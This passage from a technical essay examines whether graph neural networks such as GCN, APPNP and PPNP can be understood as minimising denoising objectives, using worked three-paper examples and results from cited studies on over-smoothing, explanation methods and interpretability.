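where φ is the penalty whose proximal operator is the activation function. Suppose that T₁ and T₂ are symmetric, that T₁ + λT₂ has only positive eigenvalues at every graph frequency λ, and that the activation function never magnifies the difference between two inputs. Then the energy has a single lowest point. Proximal steps lead there from any start if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, and steps of up to half that size never raise the energy.

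A stack that minimises therefore needs one objective for all its layers, symmetric weights, and a step size that suits the curvature. APPNP has all of these. An ordinary GCN has none of them:

- Each GCN layer has its own weight matrix, and usually its own width, so nobody could even evaluate an objective for the input features on the output.
- Training does not make the weight matrices symmetric, and without symmetry a layer is in general not the gradient of any energy.
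- The layer formula dictates the length of the step, whatever the curvature happens to be.

Zhang and Zhao give every layer its own objective, so their theorem covers the form of the layers but not the result of stacking them. They nonetheless claim a "holistic understanding" of graph neural networks as solvers of denoising problems.

Convergence does not prove that a network is minimising a familiar energy. Take the layer F ← σ(ÃFW + S), with any weight matrix W whose largest singular value is below 1. Yang and colleagues prove that repeating this layer leads to a unique fixed point, even if W is asymmetric, but they doubt that any familiar energy underlies that point. Every layer does lower the squared distance to the fixed point, but using that distance as the energy requires knowing the fixed point in advance. When W is symmetric, the fixed point can minimise a familiar energy. For example,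 EIGNN is an implicit network with symmetric weights and no activation function, and its fixed point minimises an energy of the form above, although its designers did not derive the network from one.

Yang and colleagues also show that a network with shared symmetric weights can reproduce any GCN. Their construction sets S to zero and the step size to 1 but does not bound the weights, so the guarantees of descent and convergence need not hold for the resulting network.

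### A GCN step can raise the denoising objective

The effect of the step size shows up in the row of three papers. Let S = (1, 0, 0) and c = 0.5. The input has a Dirichlet energy of 0.5 and no distance from itself, so the objective starts at 0.25. A GCN step gives ÃS = (0.500, 0.408, 0). The Dirichlet energy falls to 0.069, but the squared distance from the input rises to 0.417, and the objective becomes

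0.417 + 0.5 × 0.069 = 0.451

The lowest possible value is 0.179, and a single APPNP step with the same c reaches 0.180.

A gradient step lowers the share of the objective at frequency λ only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature there, that is, below 1/(1 + cλ). For the GCN's step size of 1/(2c), the condition is

1/(2c) < 1/(1 + cλ), or c > 1/(2 − λ)

In the example, a GCN step lowers the objective at frequency 1/2 only if c is above 0.67, and at frequency 7/6 only if c is above 1.2. The threshold falls towards 0.5 as the frequency λ approaches zero but never reaches it. So if c is 0.5 or less, a GCN step cannot lower the objective for any input on any graph.

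The GCN formula does not fix c, so one can always choose a larger value. With c = 2, the step lowers the objective at both non-zero frequencies in the example. But a large c gives fidelity to the input little weight, so the objective mostly rewards smoothness and does little denoising. A larger c also stops helping as more layers are added. The next table shows a GCN whose weight matrices are all the identity, with c = 1 and the original input as S throughout. ReLU has no effect because no value is negative.

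| Layers | Denoising objective | Dirichlet energy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.603 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 0.714 | 0 |

The same layers steadily lower the Dirichlet energy but, after the first layer, steadily raise the denoising objective. Ma and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving each layer its own denoising problem, but then the network as a whole is not denoising any single signal.

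### When the minimum is useless

Apart from a constant factor, Zhang and Zhao's objective for a complete GCN is

‖F‖² − tr(FᵀÃFT), with every entry of F at least zero

Let t be the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of T. No eigenvalue of Ã exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the second term is at most t‖F‖², and the objective is at least (1 − t)‖F‖². If t is below 1, this bound is positive for every signal except the all-zero one, which is therefore the only minimiser.

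The three-paper example, with one feature and T = 0.8 in every layer, meets all the conditions for minimisation. The layers share an objective, T is symmetric because it is a single number, and the step is short enough.

| Layers | Values at the three papers | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.600 |
| 1 | (0.400, 0.327, 0) | 0.089 |
| 2 | (0.267, 0.218, 0.107) | 0.031 |
| 5 | (0.099, 0.115, 0.088) | 0.006 |
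| 10 | (0.031, 0.038, 0.031) | 0.001 |

This network does minimise its objective, but its output becomes less useful as it gets closer to the minimum. The first paper's score still stands out after one or two layers, but after ten it differs from the third paper's by about a third of one per cent, and both are close to zero.

Larger weights do not produce a better minimum. If T is above 1 in the example, scaling up a smooth signal lowers the objective without limit, so there is no minimum. If T is exactly 1, the objective is the Dirichlet energy, and fully over-smoothed signals minimise it. In each of these cases, the objective has no minimum that contains the information a classifier needs.

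A GCN's output is therefore useful because the steps stop before the features reach a minimum. The designer chooses the depth and training sets the weights to improve accuracy, regardless of how close the features get to a minimum. APPNP is different, since its exact minimiser is about as accurate as its output after ten steps.

### Almost any linear layer has an objective

It is also surprisingly easy to find an objective for a given layer. Let Ψ be any symmetric matrix that has an inverse, and let the layer's output be ΨS. Consider the function

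‖F − S‖² + tr(Fᵀ(Ψ⁻¹ − I)F)

Half its gradient is F − S + (Ψ⁻¹ − I)F = Ψ⁻¹F − S, which is zero exactly when F = ΨS. The output is therefore a stationary point of a denoising problem with a quadratic penalty. If all the eigenvalues of Ψ are positive, it is the minimum.

For example, suppose a layer ignores the citation links and mixes the scores of the first and third papers, which are not linked. It turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1) into (0.4, 0, 0.6), and leaves the middle paper's score unchanged. The formula gives this layer the penalty 2(F₁ − F₃)², which is a valid smoothness penalty for a graph that links the first and third papers, but not for the citation graph.

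The construction also works for Ã, whose eigenvalues in the example are 1, 1/2 and −1/6. These give penalties of 0, 1 and −7 at the three frequencies. On this account, GCN propagation gives the exact stationary point of one problem instead of taking a single gradient step on another. But that point is a saddle, because the objective curves downwards at the highest frequency.

*Constructing an Interpretable Deep Denoiser by Unrolling Graph Laplacian Regularizer* (2024) uses a theorem of this kind to design an image denoiser. The theorem covers symmetric filters whose eigenvalues are positive and at most 1, for which the penalty is never negative. The paper starts from an image filter known to work, computes an approximate penalty matrix from it, unrolls a solver for the resulting problem and trains the solver's parameters. It uses the objective as a starting point for the design, and the method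 does not require the objective to explain anything.

An objective made to fit a layer explains little, because it has as many free parameters as the layer. For Cora's 2,708 papers, a symmetric penalty matrix has 3,667,986 free parameters. PPNP's penalty is cL, and the graph determines L, so only c is free. That is why we learn something definite about the network from the PPNP identity.

Papers have assigned several objectives to the GCN. The table gives the minimiser of each for S = (1, 0, 0) in the three-paper example.

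| Source | Objective | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | ‖F − S‖² + c·tr(FᵀLF), here with c = 1 | (0.718, 0.188, 0.051) |
| Liu and colleagues, for Elastic GNN | tr(FᵀLF) | (0.286, 0.350, 0.286), if the descent starts at S |
| Zhang and Zhao | ‖F‖² − tr(FᵀÃFT) with F ≥ 0, here with T = 0.8 | (0, 0, 0) |
| *Beyond Graph Convolutional Network* | −tr(FᵀS) + ½·tr(FᵀLF) with F ≥ 0 | none |

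The algebra that leads from each objective to the layer is sound, except for the last, which needs a truncated series. But the objectives imply different purposes for the layer. Fully minimising the first would keep the first paper's score well above the others, minimising the second would lose track of which paper had the score, and minimising the third would erase all the scores. We can't tell from the layer's formula which objective describes the network, so any reason to prefer one has to come from how trained networks behave.

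### Choosing what to measure

Most measurements on trained networks use a Dirichlet energy, which has two common forms. The unnormalised form sums ‖Fᵢ − Fⱼ‖² over the edges, and the normalised form is the degree-scaled tr(FᵀLF). *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (Bison and Sperduti, 2025) shows that the two are not interchangeable, because the unnormalised energy is zero when all nodes have identical features, while the normalised energy is zero when the features are proportional to the square roots of the node degrees.

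A mismatched energy can fail to detect over-smoothing, or suggest it when the features are only shrinking. The signal (0.286, 0.350, 0.286) is fully over-smoothed by the GCN's own standard, but its unnormalised energy is 0.008, not zero. In the network with T = 0.8, the signal's shape hardly changes after the first several layers, but the unnormalised energy keeps falling by 36% per layer because the features shrink. Bison and Sperduti call this over-shrinking. They argue that one recent paper attributed over-smoothing to contractive layers only because it used the wrong energy for its networks.

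They also point out that the normalised energy fails a widely cited definition of a smoothness measure, which requires the measure to be zero when all nodes have identical features. They propose matching the energy to the network's operator instead of looking for one measure that suits all networks. For a GCN with self-loops, the matching energy is the normalised energy with self-loops.

### Energies in trained GCNs

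If trained GCNs minimised a Dirichlet energy, that energy should collapse as layers are added. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tuned and trained GCNs with 2 to 64 layers on seven node-classification datasets, along with three networks designed to resist over-smoothing. The GCN's accuracy fell steeply with depth. On Cora it went from 77.1% with two layers to 36.0% with eight, and was 31.9% with 16, 32 and 64 layers, as if the network were giving every paper the same class. But the Dirichlet energy did not show the exponential fall that earlier papers had suggested.

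The mean average distance, which depends only on the angles between the feature vectors of nearby nodes, did fall somewhat. Kormann and colleagues infer that the vectors in deep GCNs point in increasingly similar directions while growing longer. The features in Di Giovanni and colleagues' residual networks also became smoother in shape while their ordinary Dirichlet energy rose. These networks therefore seem to smooth the shape of the features without reducing the energy.

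The smoothing does not account for all of the lost accuracy. On Photo and the graph of words from the Roman Empire article, accuracy dropped at smaller depths than the angles did. Kormann and colleagues suspect that the extra neighbours carry no useful information about the label.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Sheaf Neural Networks*, measured networks before and after training. Sheaf networks use matrices on the edges to translate the features of two linked nodes into a common form before comparing them. The baselines were a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE. Without training, the normalised Dirichlet energy of these three fell by six to eight orders of magnitude within 128 layers on Cora, Citeseer and Texas. In trained GCNs on Cora, the energy hardly fell, although accuracy dropped sharply beyond eight layers.

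Dong and colleagues link this plateau to an effect of biases that an earlier survey reported. A bias is a vector that a layer adds to every node's features. The degree-scaled energy of a constant signal is above zero on most graphs, so a bias can restore some energy at every layer. None of the objectives in the table above includes a bias.

Two of the sheaf networks served as controls. Their edge matrices cancel out, so they spread information in the same way as a GCN, but with several copies of each channel. They collapsed like the GCN when untrained, but after training they kept an accuracy of about 80% at every depth, as did the sheaf networks that should do better in theory. Dong and colleagues conclude that one should use untrained networks to study what the operator does, which is reasonable for their purpose. For the denoising reading, the result means that the theory of the operator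 predicts how untrained networks behave but is not a good guide to trained ones.

Both papers compared separate networks of different depths, which does not directly test minimisation. A direct test would be to take a single trained GCN, write down the objective assigned to each layer using that layer's actual weights, and compute the objective's value before and after the layer. This would take little computation, but neither paper did it.

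### When propagation removes noise

Propagation might still remove noise without minimising anything, as plain averaging does. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks*, ask when this happens. They assume that the observed features are clean features plus independent, zero-mean noise. Their linear network applies the series for the PPNP solution, cut off after a fixed number of propagation steps, followed by a single weight matrix.

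Their key quantity is a connectivity factor τ, which measures how evenly a node's output draws on the other nodes. It is 1 if every node draws equally on all n nodes and n if every node draws only on itself. The noise that remains is at most of the order of

τ·log(n)/n

so large, well-connected graphs remove the most. (The lemma states this bound for the total over all nodes, which cannot be right. Averaging over n nodes leaves 1/n of the noise variance at each of them, and the total over the n nodes does not shrink. The bound makes sense for one node at a time.) A theorem then compares two versions of the network, one trained on noisy features and one on clean features, and concludes that they perform almost equally well if the graph is large and training is long enough.

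The theorem assumes that τ/n approaches zero as the graph grows, which is impossible for a fixed α. The series starts with αS, the term that protects the signal from over-smoothing, so on any graph every node keeps at least a share α of its own input and at least α² of its own noise variance. For α = 0.1 that is only 1% of the variance, which hardly matters in practice.

More importantly, the theorem compares the network with one that smooths the clean features in the same way. If smoothing destroys part of the signal, both networks lose it, and the comparison does not measure the loss. In the three-paper example with c = 1, the exact minimiser leaves 55% of the total variance of independent noise, one multiplication by Ã leaves 43%, and repeating the multiplication indefinitely leaves 33%. The fully over-smoothed network therefore scores best on noise removal, but denoising also requires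 preserving the signal, and whether the signal survives depends on the labels and the weights.

Liu, Ying and colleagues added random noise to the features before training. On Coauthor-CS with the strongest noise, an MLP scored 22.3%, a GCN 61.3% and their own network 87.1%. On ogbn-products, a large graph, the scores were 38.1%, 72.8% and 73.4%. On Texas, the three were within four points of each other, at 55.3%, 52.5% and 56.4%. This pattern is what one would expect from averaging over neighbours, although the datasets also differ in graph size, connectivity and homophily.

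Liu, Ying and colleagues also tested another kind of noise, flipping individual features at random, and those results fit less well. When each feature on Cora had a 10% chance of being flipped, a GCN scored 22.9%, about the same as an MLP, while a GAT scored 70.1%. Both networks usually have two layers, so the number of propagation steps does not explain the gap. On Pubmed, the accuracy of their own network rose from 53.0% to 70.4% as the chance of a flip rose from 10% to 40%. Noise removal gives no reason to expect more noise to help, and they do not discuss this result.

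### Training a network to descend

Even when a network is trained on the objective its layers are supposed to lower, the layers do not automatically lower it. Hadou and Ribeiro (2025), in *Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, trained graph networks to solve quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Each problem had 80 variables and 45 constraints, plus limits on the range of ten variables. The variables and constraints are the nodes of the graph.

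The method imitates dual ascent, an algorithm that gives each constraint a multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating it. One network finds good values for the variables given the current multipliers, and another raises the multipliers of constraints that those values violate. Each network has 14 unrolled layers, each containing three ordinary graph layers, so the architecture doesn't force an unrolled layer to take a descent step.

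Hadou and Ribeiro therefore added the requirement to the training. In the first network, the average size of the gradient after each layer must be at most 0.98 times its size before the layer. In the second, the average constraint violation must fall to at most 0.95 times its previous size. These requirements are mild, since a factor of 0.98 per layer reduces the gradient by only 25% over 14 layers. Training enforces them by adjusting a penalty for each layer, which adds almost no computation.

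On 400 new problems, the networks with these requirements made steady progress from layer to layer, while the same networks without them oscillated. The requirements also reduced the mean squared error of the final solution from 0.454 to 0.133 and the mean constraint violation from 0.094 to 0.049. The advantage grew on problems unlike those in the training data.

The unconstrained networks were trained to reach a low objective at the last layer, yet their earlier layers did not descend. This suggests that a GCN need not descend either, since training a node classifier does not reward a low objective at any layer. However, the layers in this experiment are freer than those of APPNP or TWIRLS, which descend by construction. The requirements also apply to an average over problems, so a single problem can still violate them. It is unclear whether forcing a classifier to descend would improve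 it, because the lowest point of the objective is zero for a GCN with small weights, whereas in a quadratic program it is the solution being sought.

### Can an approximate energy still predict behaviour?

Defenders of the denoising reading can accept that trained GCNs do not minimise anything and still argue that a denoising objective can be useful without being exact. Zhang and Zhao propose using the denoising problems that correspond to networks to understand what those networks can do in practice. For this purpose, the objective must predict how a design change affects the results, but it need not be correct about every layer.

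The claim that the fidelity term helps GCNII cope with depth is a fair test. GCNII's layers have different, asymmetric weights, so it isn't guaranteed to minimise the objective assigned to it, but it copes with depth better than the GCN in Kormann and colleagues' experiments. The table also includes G², a network that learns how fast each feature at each node should change.

| Graph | Network | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | 64 layers |
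|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1% | 36.0% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Cora | GCNII | 76.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Cora | G² | 74.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| Pubmed | GCN | 87.7% | 83.0% | 79.3% | 40.5% |
| Pubmed | GCNII | 88.3% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Pubmed | G² | 87.6% | 86.8% | 80.3% | 63.2% |
| Photo | GCN | 86.0% | 48.6% | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Photo | GCNII | 86.9% | 85.5% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
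| Photo | G² | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.6% | 77.2% |

The prediction is correct for GCNII on all three graphs, but the fidelity term may not be the reason. G² is nearly as stable on Cora and Photo without adding the input back at each layer. The control networks of Dong and colleagues also stayed accurate at depth, although they spread information just as a GCN does. Another position paper, cited by Kormann and colleagues, argues that researchers have confused over-smoothing with vanishing gradients, a training problem in which the early layers of a deep network receive almost no signal about how to change. Both GCNII and G² could ease that problem, since each can carry features past a layer nearly unchanged.

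The reply is more convincing where an objective predicts something that its rivals do not. When Hou and colleagues attacked TWIRLS, for example, the shape of the penalty predicted which version would fail as they added more false edges. But TWIRLS's layers are derived from its objective, whereas GCNII's only resemble layers derived that way. A comparable experiment on GCNII would set α to zero, which removes the fidelity term, and keep the weight matrices close to the identity, which helps gradients pass through the layers. If accuracy then collapsed with depth, as it did for APPNP with α = 0, the approximate energy would explain something about a trained network even though the network does not minimise that energy.

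## Does the denoising reading explain a particular prediction?

Of all the networks so far, PPNP should be the easiest to explain, because its output is the exact minimiser of the denoising objective. Before the softmax, the class scores of node i are

Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with Π = α(I − (1 − α)Ã)⁻¹

where xⱼ holds the input features of node j and the sum runs over every node in the graph. The graph and α fix the weights Πᵢⱼ before training starts. In the row of three papers with α = 1/2, the first paper's weights are 0.718 for itself, 0.188 for the middle paper and 0.051 for the third.

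### Exact contributions and what-if questions

Suppose the network has to choose between mathematics and physics. A paper's lead is its mathematics score minus its physics score, and f gives the three papers leads of −0.3, 1 and 2. Based on its own words alone, the network would classify the first paper as physics. The contributions to that paper's final lead are −0.215 from itself, 0.188 from the middle paper and 0.103 from the third. They add up to 0.076, so the other two papers change the prediction to mathematics.

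The third paper has about a quarter of the middle paper's weight but contributes more than half as much, because its own lead is larger, so weight alone does not measure how much a node mattered. The contributions also account for the probabilities, since the final lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities.

If a paper's features change, only its own term in the sum changes, and running f once more gives the exact new result. Removing the features requires choosing what to replace them with, because f may not give equal scores to a paper with no words. If the third paper had equal scores for both subjects, the first paper's lead would be −0.027 and the prediction would be physics.

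Removing a link is more ambiguous. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge, which changes the node degrees and so the weights on the remaining edges, from blocking only the messages along it. The choice between the two can determine PPNP's prediction, as it does here for the link between the second and third papers.

| Change | Weights on the three papers | First paper's lead | Prediction |
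|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.718, 0.188, 0.051 | 0.076 | Mathematics |
| Third paper's scores made equal | 0.718, 0.188, 0.051 | −0.027 | Physics |
| Link silenced | 0.714, 0.175, 0 | −0.039 | Physics |
| Link deleted | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.025 | Mathematics |

Both changes to the link cut off the third paper, but deleting the link also lowers the middle paper's degree, which strengthens that paper's remaining link to the first. Both results are valid, but they measure the effects of different changes.

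The same analysis works for APPNP, with slightly different weights. Klicpera and colleagues point out that any two nodes influence each other equally. Running the propagation steps on a signal that is 1 at one node and 0 elsewhere therefore gives all the weights for that node, without the large matrix that PPNP needs.

An exact explanation can still be very long. In the version of Cora that Klicpera and colleagues used, two papers are 5.3 links apart on average. Ten propagation steps therefore give a typical paper non-zero contributions from most of the graph's 2,810 papers.

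### What the sum leaves out

The sum does not explain the scores f(xⱼ) it starts from. In those experiments, f was a neural network with 64 hidden units that took 2,879 word features per paper as input. If f were linear, we could split the sum further into contributions from single words. SGC is linear in this way, so each word in each paper makes an exact contribution to SGC's scores. But a list of these contributions would not explain why training gave a word its weight.

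The weights Πᵢⱼ also do not depend on the task. If the labels were years of publication instead of subjects, the third paper would still have a weight of 0.051. The objective penalizes every difference between linked papers, whether it comes from a mistake by f or is real, as when a physics paper cites mathematicians. In the example, the network predicts a different subject from the one the first paper's own words suggest, and we would need the true label to know whether this removed noise or information.

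The score credited to a paper's own features may depend partly on what f learned from links elsewhere in the graph, and the sum does not separate out that part. When f is trained with propagation, the error at a labelled paper also adjusts how f scores the unlabelled papers around it, so f learns from many more texts than the 20 labelled ones per class. Klicpera and colleagues trained f this way, then switched propagation off and classified each paper from its own words, and this could be much more accurate than training without propagation.

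### Where the exact sum breaks down

In a GCN, the activation function between propagation steps is enough to prevent fixed contributions.

If a hidden feature has transformed values of −1 at the first paper and 2 at the middle one, propagation gives the first paper 0.5 × (−1) + 0.408 × 2 = 0.316, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Without the middle paper, the result would be −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the middle paper appears to contribute 0.316. But its contribution depends on which other values are present. If we first remove the first paper's value, the middle paper raises the result from 0 to 0.816.

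For any one input, we can record which values ReLU set to zero and treat the network as linear with that pattern fixed. If the network has no biases, the input's contributions then add up exactly to the scores. We can't rely on these contributions to predict the effect of changing the input, because the change can alter which values ReLU sets to zero. The random-walk account of influence in a GCN is also limited because it holds only in expectation, whereas the PPNP weights hold for every input.

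Attention causes a different problem for the sum, because changing a node's features also changes the weights. If a GAT layer attends to three nodes with equal scores, each has a weight of 1/3, and deleting one raises the other two to 1/2. The weights in TWIRLS and the smoothing weights in ADA-UGNN also depend on the features. For these networks, we can still write a prediction as a weighted sum after computing it, but we have to recompute the weights to find out how changing or deleting a node would affect the prediction.

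### Searching for the part of the graph that matters

Other explanation methods do not need a network with a convenient formula. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a small subgraph and a few features that are enough for the trained network to make its prediction. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the quantity it maximises as

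H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

where H measures uncertainty about the prediction Y, and G_S and X_S are the chosen subgraph and features. The trained network fixes the first term, so the method looks for a part of the input that leaves little uncertainty. In practice, it learns a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, with a penalty on the size of the selection. PGExplainer trains one model to produce such explanations for many inputs, and CF-GNNExplainer instead looks for the fewest edge removals that change the prediction.

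These methods identify either the part of the input that is enough for the prediction or the part whose change would alter it, and these can be different parts of a graph. Suppose a network classifies a molecule as toxic because it contains a certain group of atoms, and the molecule has two copies of that group. Either copy is enough for the prediction, so removing just one doesn't change it. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call an explanation faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary. They measure faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the sufficiency and necessity scores, which is zero if either score is zero. They prove that for some tasks, the smallest subgraph that identifies the class has a faithfulness of zero.

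Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Removing edges produces graphs unlike those in the training data, so the output may change only because the input is unfamiliar. The two meanings of "removing an edge" add another difficulty. Di Mauro and colleagues tested their effect on nine graph-classification datasets. They scored edges with integrated gradients, which switches the edges on gradually and adds up each one's effect on the output. They ranked the edges twice, once treating switching off an edge as deletion and once as silencing. They then removed the top-ranked edges in both ways and measured the drop in the predicted class's score.

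For GIN, which adds up the messages from a node's neighbours, the two kinds of removal are identical, and the results agreed to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets. Results were available for 11 combinations of a dataset with either a GCN or GATv2, a later version of GAT. In nine of these, each ranking did better than the other under the kind of removal used to build it. An evaluation can therefore favour an explanation merely because both use the same definition of removal.

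GNNExplainer had the same problem, but less consistently. The score of a fixed GNNExplainer ranking depended on the kind of removal in seven of the 11 cases, and repeated runs from different starting points often gave different results. PPNP doesn't need the search, because one can directly compute its output under either kind of removal.

GNNExplainer also explains one graph at a time. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025), which applied it to a graph network from particle physics, found that users have to pick the examples themselves, with no guarantee that a conclusion from one graph holds for others.

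### Circuits and features inside trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the parts of a trained network compute, and researchers have recently extended it from language models to graph networks. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between neurons that carry out a particular computation. Their method estimates how much each connection affects the output by comparing the network's activity on a normal input and a corrupted one. It then joins the most important connections into complete paths from input to output.

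In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained to compute shortest-path distances from a source node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes these distances by repeatedly adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the link to that neighbour, then giving the node the smallest sum. A method for finding circuits picked out ten of the network's 18,240 connections. Used alone, this circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing it raised the loss to about 21,871. An earlier theorem had predicted this minimal circuit for networks trained to have few active connections, so the experiment confirms that the method can find a known answer.

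A second network learned shortest paths together with reachability, meaning whether any path from the source to a node exists. It computed reachability from its internal estimate of the distance rather than by a separate procedure. Its reachability output was 2.65 minus 0.29 times that estimate, so it classified a node as reachable when the estimate was small enough. Test accuracy did not reveal this shortcut, because the reachability answers were correct on every test graph.

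Neither network is a denoiser, because distances along a path should differ from node to node and making them agree would destroy the answer. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* that message-passing networks can learn shortest paths, minimum spanning trees and some other algorithms from small training graphs, with guarantees for graphs of any size. They also prove that standard networks cannot learn certain other tasks. These networks take minimums or apply small neural networks to messages, so their layers differ from a GCN's. Still, we cannot tell whether a network smooths just from knowing that it passes messages. We have to examine its weights to find out what it computes.

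Circuits are harder to read in larger networks. He, Jenne and colleagues studied a network with 99,712 connections that performed seven graph algorithms, and found that related tasks share connections. For example, the circuits for three algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks that build on it. The network's test accuracy on depth-first search was only 36%.

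The largest example is GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind with 36.7 million parameters. Its 16 message-passing layers work on a global mesh of 40,962 nodes. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth layer. The autoencoder represents the 512 numbers at each node as a combination of at most 32 patterns from a learned dictionary of 4,096. The method is related to sparse coding, the problem that LISTA solves, but here it describes a network's internal state.

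One of the patterns tracked tropical cyclones. As a detector, it had an F1 score (which combines missed storms and false alarms) of 0.48 out of 1, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the strength of this pattern at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm grew stronger or weaker with the pattern but kept roughly the same path. For moderate changes, the wind and air pressure around the eye stayed in balance, but the largest increase gave a physically impossible result.

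This is causal evidence about what a trained network represents, which the formula for a layer could not provide. The account is incomplete because the study does not trace how earlier layers detect a cyclone. Some of the other patterns followed the model's mesh instead of the weather. Patterns from a randomly initialised GraphCast also had daily and yearly cycles, so these cycles alone do not show that training taught the network anything.

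### Changing propagation after training

The same kind of intervention can test the denoising reading. With α = 1, every APPNP step returns the original scores, so switching propagation on or off after training amounts to changing α. Klicpera and colleagues ran one such test by using propagation only for making predictions.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Inherently Good Generalizers*, repeated that test more widely. They trained an ordinary MLP and added propagation steps only at test time, on nodes that were not in the training graph. The table shows the version that corresponds to APPNP. Products is a large co-purchase graph, and the Flickr graph here is larger than the one with 7,575 nodes.

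| Dataset | MLP | Propagation added after training | Propagation throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 56.2% | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| Photo | 75.6% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Coauthor-CS | 87.5% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| ArXiv | 53.9% | 63.3% | 69.2% |
| Products | 56.2% | 65.7% | 70.4% |
| Flickr | 46.4% | 44.3% | 45.3% |

The first two columns of results use the same trained weights, so propagation alone accounts for the difference between them. On the first four graphs, it provides nearly all the benefit of a graph network. The results are similar for a GCN, which has activation functions between its propagation steps. On Cora, inserting a GCN's propagation steps into an MLP raises its accuracy from 55.3% to 75.9%, compared with 74.8% for a GCN trained in the usual way. On ArXiv and Products, training with propagation adds another five or six points, so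 the weights do adapt to it there. On Flickr, propagation lowers accuracy in the APPNP version, but inserting a GCN's propagation steps raises the MLP's accuracy from 46.4% to 49.6%.

These results are good evidence that smoothing improves predictions on many graphs, but they do not show that the full denoising objective works better than plain averaging. Yang, Wu and colleagues set α to 0 in their APPNP, which removes the fidelity term. The figures are also averages over many nodes, so explaining a particular prediction requires a separate test.

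Such a test could keep f fixed and change only the solver. In the mathematics example, the first paper's lead is −0.021 after one propagation step, 0.052 after two and 0.076 at the exact minimum. A network that stopped after one step would predict physics, because no information from the third paper would have reached the first yet. The early stop, rather than the objective, would explain this prediction, since the objective's minimiser gives the opposite answer. With more steps, the prediction agrees with the minimiser.

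Changing α tests how much the prediction depends on smoothing. At α = 0.6 the exact lead is −0.019, so putting slightly more weight on fidelity reverses the prediction. At α = 0.1 the lead is 0.63. Both tests take little compute because f does not have to run again. The accuracy comparison between PPNP and APPNP does not replace them, since Klicpera and colleagues trained each network with its own solver.

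### A classifier built from named filters

*Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (Xiong, Yeap and Ban, 2026) goes further and removes learned message passing. Its classifier, WG-SRC, describes each node by nine fixed blocks of features. One block holds the raw features, five hold versions smoothed over up to three links, and three hold differences, such as a node's features minus the average of its neighbours'. WG-SRC keeps the individual features that best separate the classes in the training data, then combines two standard classifiers. One measures how far a node lies from the typical pattern of each class, and the other is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

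Xiong and colleagues compared WG-SRC with eight other methods, including APPNP, GAT and GCNII, over ten data splits. The table gives the best of the eight for each dataset. The "difference share" is an estimate of how much of the useful signal at the test nodes lies in the three difference blocks. Computers is a co-purchase graph like Photo.

| Dataset | Best other method | WG-SRC | Without difference blocks | Raw features only | Difference share |
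|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 76.8% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 63.5% | 15% |
| Photo | 88.4% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 76.9% | 15% |
| Chameleon | 71.6% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 44.7% | 38% |
| Cornell | 72.4% | 75.4% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 37% |
| Texas | 84.3% | 86.3% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 40% |
| Wisconsin | 83.3% | 84.3% | 79.2% | 88.6% | 33% |

WG-SRC was ahead on all six datasets, by 1.5 points on average. The margins on the last three mean little because their test sets have only 37, 38 and 51 nodes, and a single node changes the score by two to three points. Chameleon's duplicate nodes are also a problem here. Even so, fixed filters with simple classifiers can clearly match trained graph networks on these benchmarks. A network's good accuracy on them is therefore no evidence that its layers have learned an elaborate computation or that they solve an optimisation problem.

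A smoothing account fits the two co-purchase graphs well. Using the graph there adds 12 to 15 points over the raw features, and removing the difference blocks helps slightly. On Wisconsin, the raw features alone beat the full classifier by more than four points, so the graph blocks mostly hurt performance.

A block's share is a poor guide to how much removing it hurts the classifier. Difference blocks have a 38% share on Chameleon, yet removing them lowers the score by only half a point. Their share is smaller on Wisconsin, but removing them there lowers the score by five points. One reason is that a difference block is nearly redundant. A linear classifier that has both a node's features and its neighbours' average can subtract one from the other, apart from the effects of rescaling and feature selection. Removing the block therefore affects how easily the classifier finds the information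 more than whether the information is available. Xiong and colleagues describe their contribution as "operational rather than leaderboard or causal in scope".

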